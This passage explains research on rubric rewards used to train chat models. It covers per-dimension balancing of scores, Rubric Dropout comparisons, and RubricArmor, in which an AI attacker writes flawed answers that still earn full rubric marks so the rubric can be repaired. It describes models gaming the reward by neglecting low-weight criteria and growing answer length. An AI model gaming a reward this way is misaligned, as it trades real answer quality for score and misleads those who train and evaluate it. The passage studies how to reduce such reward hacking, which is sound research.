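A total score can rise while scores on some criteria fall. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. During training, the total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated and the score for conciseness fell. Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated the total, so the model could raise it by neglecting the others.

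Their remedy compares answers within each dimension before combining the results:

standardized mark = (answer's mark − average mark) ÷ standard deviation

The method then averages an answer's standardized marks with equal weights. Suppose a rubric gives 90% of its weight to facts and 10% to style, and three answers receive marks for both.

| Answer | Facts | Style | Weighted sum | Balanced score |
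|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.35 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

The weighted sum favours A despite its poor style, while the balanced score favours B, which does reasonably well on both style and facts. A plain average of the two marks would put C well ahead of A, because the marks for style are further apart than those for facts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a similar problem with single criteria, where some move the total more than others even when the weights are equal and the judge can tell good answers from bad. Xia and colleagues found that the plain average did worse than the original weighted sum.

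They also compared their method with Rubric Dropout. These are average scores over the last third of training:

| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA (research questions) | GPQA Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Half the criteria dropped | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

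Balancing helped least in medicine, where the weights were already the most even. The 9-point gain on GPQA Diamond is uncertain because the benchmark has only 198 questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the gap between ProRubric and the weighted sum on the same questions ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points over three runs. Balancing also slowed the growth in length but didn't stop it. At the end of training, chat answers were 13% shorter than with the weighted sum, but still longer than they had been 200 steps earlier.

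Balancing a rubric's criteria can't add a quality that the rubric leaves out. For chat, Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward from a model trained on human preferences, after removing the part that the rubric's dimensions already explained. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 79.6. The preference reward alone reached 77.1, well above the balanced rubric. Arena-Hard measures which of two answers a judge prefers overall, which gives a preference reward an advantage, but the result suggests that this rubric's omissions did more harm than its imbalance.

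### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for omissions in advance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of an answer which says that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives it full marks. Their method searches for such answers in a loop:

1. An AI attacker writes a bad answer that should meet every criterion.
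2. A judge checks it against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the answer has a serious fault.
3. If it does, another AI agent revises the rubric.
4. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted revision. On pairs of answers where one is known to be better, the repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Asking a model to describe possible faults in a rubric, without writing a bad answer, gave 71.7%. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer, with an average of 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, up from 4.4.

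Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on the repaired rubrics, still adding up the items with equal weights. Their method came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. A better rubric can therefore help even when its items are combined the same way. But they didn't track whether rubric scores and quality drifted apart during training, so their evidence of reduced reward hacking is indirect.

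The repair takes many model calls for each question, and the same language model plays the attacker, the second judge and the repairer. The rubric therefore won't penalize faults that this model doesn't recognize. The attacker might easily produce a padded report on street trees, which would lead to a new criterion about the cost of watering. A false claim with a convincing citation would be harder to catch, because the second judge doesn't receive the cited source.
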